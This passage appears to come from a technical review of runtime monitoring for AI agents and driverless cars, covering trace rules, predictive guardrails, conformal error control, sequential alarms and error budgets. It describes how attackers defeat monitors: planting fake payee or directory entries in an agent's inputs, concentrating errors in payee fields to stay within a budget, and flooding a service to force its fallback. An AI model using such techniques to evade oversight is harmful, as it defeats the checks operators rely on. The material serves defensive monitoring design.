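| Banking: any transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% (6 of 25) |
| Office work: any data sent without approval | 42.5% | 15.2% (7 of 46) |
| Office work: any email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

The benign samples for one model are very small. Across all models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms in 700 benign banking runs, and the recipient rule removed 37 in 1,376 office runs.

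The narrower rules have a new weakness because they rely on the trace, and an attacker can write part of it. The researchers planted a fake account or directory entry in the material the agent read. The payee rule then accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged, and the recipient rule accepted the attacker's address in 99%.

To close this gap, the researchers changed the rules to trust a payee or recipient only if the details were returned by a lookup that the agent itself had made. The planted line then never worked, and detection and false alarms did not change. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup could still defeat the rule. The old and new versions give identical results on runs without this attack, so a team that tested only on such runs could not tell that the old version was unsafe.

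Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace should have 12 fields. These cover the tool, the action, its object and its recipient, as well as the time, who acted, where the data came from and how far that source can be trusted. The rest identify the approval and the session, and describe the system's state before and after the event. The software already has this information when it calls a tool, so recording it should add little overhead.

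### Guardrails that predict risk

Some systems instead use a second model to predict what each action would lead to before the agent takes it, and the guardrail blocks the action if the prediction looks dangerous. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with four agents on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. The table shows results with and without a guardrail that can block actions.

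| Agent's model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail made all four agents safer on digital tasks, but they usually completed less work. On household tasks it clearly helped only one. It also multiplied the amount of text the models had to process by 6.31 on digital tasks and 3.15 on household tasks.

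The predictions were often accurate overall but missed many of the risky actions. This can happen when risky actions are rare. If 5% of actions are risky, a predictor that catches only 40% of them and never raises a false alarm is right 97% of the time. Several predictors also caught a much smaller share of risks when predicting more than one action ahead.

One experiment raises doubts about whether the predictions caused the safety gains. Reversing every prediction, so that the guardrail blocked what it should have allowed, raised Qwen's safety score to 90.1 but lowered its completion score to 13.7, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

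*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a finding that a monitor following a run step by step can be good at ranking runs by risk but still give poor first warnings when operators tolerate only a few false alarms.

### Keeping an error rate near its target

Conformal prediction, described in the section on temporal logic, assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) drops this assumption and corrects the predictions as errors come in.

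Suppose a car predicts an area in which a pedestrian will be one second from now, and keeps out of that area. If the pedestrian turns up outside it, the prediction was an error. The target error rate is $\alpha$, say 10%. The method keeps a working level $\alpha_t$ that sets the size of the area, where a lower level means a larger area. After each prediction it updates the level:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

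Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With $\gamma = 0.005$, the value in the original experiments, an error lowers the level by 0.0045 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.0005, so nine correct predictions cancel one error.

Adding up the updates over $T$ predictions gives the total number of errors:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{err}_t = \alpha T + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}$$

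The level can't go far below 0 or above 1, because below 0 the area covers every possible position and an error is impossible, while above 1 the area is empty and an error is certain. The last term therefore stays bounded as $T$ grows, and the share of errors approaches 10% however the pedestrians behave. If the level starts at 0.1, the number of errors never exceeds 10% of the predictions by more than 21.

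Those 21 extra errors can all occur in a row. The first 23 predictions could all be wrong, which would last 2.3 seconds at ten predictions per second. The danger is greater after a long run of correct predictions. After 1,800 in a row, the level would reach 1, and the next 223 predictions could all be wrong. A larger step size shortens these streaks but makes the size of the area vary more from one moment to the next.

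Such streaks should be rare. *SPLICE* (2026), which uses the method to fill gaps in time series, notes that the worst case requires an adversarial sequence of errors. Gibbs and Candès tried the method on share-price volatility. Its error rate over two-year periods stayed within the range that independent 10% errors would produce, even during the 2008 financial crisis. But because the method controls a long-run average, a car that relies on it still needs an error budget over a short window.

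### Tests that stay valid at every step

Operators also need an alarm that sounds when the error rate rises. Ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at a fixed amount of data. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that checking such a test repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm. If the error rate never rises, a company that tests each day's new data at the 5% level still has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days.

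A sequential test avoids this by keeping a running score. Suppose an error rate of 1% is acceptable and 5% is not. The score starts at 1. Each error multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5, and each correct step multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. As long as the chance of an error is at most 1% at every step, the score doesn't rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm set at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely, no matter how long the system runs or how often someone checks the score.

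Two errors in the first seven steps trigger an alarm, as do three in the first 47. If the error rate is 5% from the start, the alarm takes between 73 and 112 steps on average.

The guarantee requires the chance of an error to stay at or below 1% whatever happened in earlier steps. Clustered errors break this condition. If a detector misses a pedestrian in the first two frames because the person is wearing a dark coat, the two misses set off the alarm, even if the detector's long-run error rate is well below 1%.

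*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem for agents. A second model scores the run after every action, and the test converts these scores into evidence that the task will fail. Scores within a run depend on one another, so the researchers set the alarm threshold from whole runs. They record the strongest evidence of failure in each successful calibration run and choose a threshold that few of these values exceed. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of successful runs will cause an alarm, they need at least 59 successful calibration runs.

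A simpler method may be good enough. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes one that raises an alarm as soon as any score falls below a fixed threshold, also calibrated on whole runs. On mathematics problems, it caught somewhat fewer wrong answers than E-valuator but much earlier, about halfway through the solution. An earlier alarm may be worth more than a few extra detections when the harm comes from a late step.

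Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare a model's error rate in use with its rate before release. Their test raises an alarm only when a lower bound on the average error rate since release exceeds an upper bound on the earlier rate by more than a chosen tolerance, so harmless changes in the data do not trigger it.

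An error rate averaged since release is slow to reflect a decline after a long good period. If a system makes errors on 1% of steps for 10,000 steps and then on 5%, the average takes another 3,333 steps to reach 2%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. Some false alarms are then inevitable in the long run, so designers control the average time between them.

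The system may be unsafe even when such a test raises no alarm, because the alarm requires strong evidence that the error rate is too high. A more cautious operator could restrict the system whenever the upper bound on its error rate is above the limit, as in the tests before release. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) points out a drawback: a wide upper bound can trigger a fallback even when the risk is at a safe level. The cautious approach makes sense when errors could injure someone, but waiting for evidence of a problem is usually acceptable for errors such as misfiled invoices.

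### Error budgets for a service

Google's engineers use error budgets to balance reliability against the speed of change. Their book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) defines the budget as the difference between the reliability target and perfect reliability, so if 99.9% of requests have to succeed, 0.1% may fail. Developers may release new versions until the budget runs out, and then they stop releasing and work on reliability.

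A second book, *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), explains how to warn people before the budget is gone by tracking the burn rate, which is the actual error rate divided by the permitted one. A 30-day budget lasts 30 days at a burn rate of 1 and five days at a burn rate of 6.

Suppose an agent service files invoices at a rate of 1,000 an hour, or 720,000 in 30 days. If 99.9% have to be filed correctly, the budget is 720 errors. The workbook's suggested thresholds then give these alerts:

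| Period | Burn rate | Errors that trigger the alert | Share of the 30-day budget | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 15 in 1,000 invoices | 2% | Call an engineer at once |
| 6 hours | 6 | 36 in 6,000 invoices | 5% | Call an engineer at once |
| 3 days | 1 | 72 in 72,000 invoices | 10% | Open a ticket for working hours |

The short period catches sudden bursts, and the long one catches a slow rise that would never produce 15 errors in an hour. The workbook also suggests that each alert check a period one-twelfth as long, so that it ends soon after the errors stop.

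Burn rates suit busy services. A service that processes ten invoices an hour has a budget of only about seven errors in 30 days, and a single error triggers the one-hour alert, so an engineer would be called for every error that the budget permits. Such a service needs longer periods or a sequential test.

If the same agent also pays the invoices, unapproved payments need a separate budget of zero.

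### What to do when the budget is spent

For web services, stopping new releases is often enough. A car or an agent keeps acting in the meantime, so its own behaviour has to change. Each response can create a hazard of its own:

| Response | Car with an unreliable detector | Agent that makes payments | Possible new hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Drive at a lower speed | Limit the size of payments and hold each for an hour | Faster traffic comes up behind the car; urgent payments arrive late |
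| Fall back | Brake on radar alone | Prepare payments for staff to send | The car brakes for harmless objects; the fallback fails for the same reason |
| Ask a person | Hand over to the driver | Get a manager to approve each payment | The driver isn't ready; the manager approves without reading |
| Stop | Pull over | End the run | The car blocks a lane; the task is left half done |

Slowing down makes each error less harmful and gives the system more time to recover. At half the speed, a car travels half as far during four missed frames and needs about a quarter of the distance to brake.

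Asking a person works only if enough people are available to review the flagged runs. If the five rules from the replay study were applied to 1,000 benign runs an hour, they would flag about 293. Reviewing each one for two minutes would take ten people working full time. Reviews that take seconds would need fewer people, but the reviewers would probably miss more of the rare real attacks.

Blocking single actions also has drawbacks. In one study, agents rarely completed tasks safely after a safeguard blocked most of their unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues say this finding still needs independent replication, but it is a reason to measure what happens after a block before relying on one.

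Stopping the agent can itself break a requirement, even though it seems the safest response. Suppose the monitor ends a run after the agent has paid a supplier but before it has updated the ledger. The payment is then missing from the ledger, which is one of the forbidden end states in the section on agents. Worse, the agent may see the invoice listed as unpaid on its next run and pay it again. Engineers can avoid this by grouping the payment and the ledger entry so that either both happen or neither does, and by letting the monitor stop the agent only between groups.

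The safest action for a driverless car also depends on its surroundings. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about six metres. According to the company's recall report, the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over was meant to be the safe response, but the software chose it based on this mistake.

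The operator also needs a rule for returning to normal operation. An agent that no longer makes payments produces no new evidence about how well it makes them. The operator could let the agent keep proposing payments while staff decide, and compare its proposals with their decisions until the upper bound on its error rate is within the limit again.

### Does a budget become a licence to err?

A team with 720 permitted errors may see no reason to fix anything until it has made 700. Google partly intends this, since an unspent budget suggests that the team could release changes faster. That reasoning does not apply to errors that hurt people. For those, the budget should be an upper limit, and the team should still fix any cause of errors that it has the resources to fix.

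When fewer than the permitted 10% of the car's predictions are wrong, adaptive conformal inference shrinks the predicted area until more of them are wrong. A simple fix is to cap the level $\alpha_t$ at its target of 0.1, which lets the error rate stay below 10%. By the same arithmetic as before, the cap also reduces the maximum number of errors in any 1,000 consecutive predictions from about 300 to 121.

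A team that refused to set a budget would still tolerate some number of errors, but nobody would have decided how many or would notice when the number grew.

### Can an attacker spend the budget?

A budget counts all errors equally, so an attacker can stay within it by choosing the errors that do the most damage. If at most 1% of the fields an agent fills in may be wrong, and one field in 100 is a payee, an attacker could change every payee without exceeding the limit.

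*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses this by giving each kind of field in a tool call its own threshold and risk budget, so that correct entries in less important fields can't offset errors in payees. Its guarantee still assumes that new calls resemble the calibration data, which include some attacks, but a new kind of attack might not resemble them. Separate budgets therefore reduce the damage, but they can't replace the zero budget for unapproved payments.

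An attacker might also use up the budget on purpose to trigger the response. For example, someone could send many unreadable invoices to force the service into its fallback, which would delay payments for every customer. Giving each customer a separate budget would limit the delay to the attacker's account.

### What if the labels arrive late?

Every method in this section that tracks an error rate requires labels showing which outputs were wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that these labels often arrive too late. A misfiled invoice may go unnoticed until the supplier complains a month later. In the invoice service, an error rate of 1.44% would trigger the one-hour alert, but if labels arrived 30 days late, the agent would make more than 10,000 errors before anyone received the alert.

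Adaptive conformal inference keeps its long-run guarantee when labels arrive after a fixed delay, but it can make more errors at the start. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that if each label arrives ten steps late, the method behaves like ten separate copies that take turns, and each copy can begin with its own streak of errors. With the settings above, the first 230 predictions could all be wrong, instead of the first 23. In practice, the delay matters more when conditions change quickly. Labels that are ten steps old are still useful if the light fades over several minutes, but not if a car is passing in and out of shadows every few steps.

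Another answer is to get a few labels quickly and estimate the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to label most outputs and a small sample of true labels to correct the resulting estimate. For example, a model might flag errors in 3% of 10,000 invoices. If staff check another 200 chosen at random and find errors in 5%, while the model flags only 2% of the same 200, the model's rate is three percentage points too low on that sample, so the corrected estimate is 6%. The method turns such estimates into a sequential test with a limit on false alarms. Inaccurate model labels make the alarm slower, but the limit holds however bad they are.

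*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) goes further by estimating the error during operation without any true labels. Zhang and colleagues object that the guarantees of such methods rest on assumptions about the model that are hard to check. For the invoice service, paying staff to check 200 invoices a day seems well worth the money to avoid those assumptions.

Rules about order avoid the problem, because a monitor can detect that a payment has no approval as soon as the agent proposes it.
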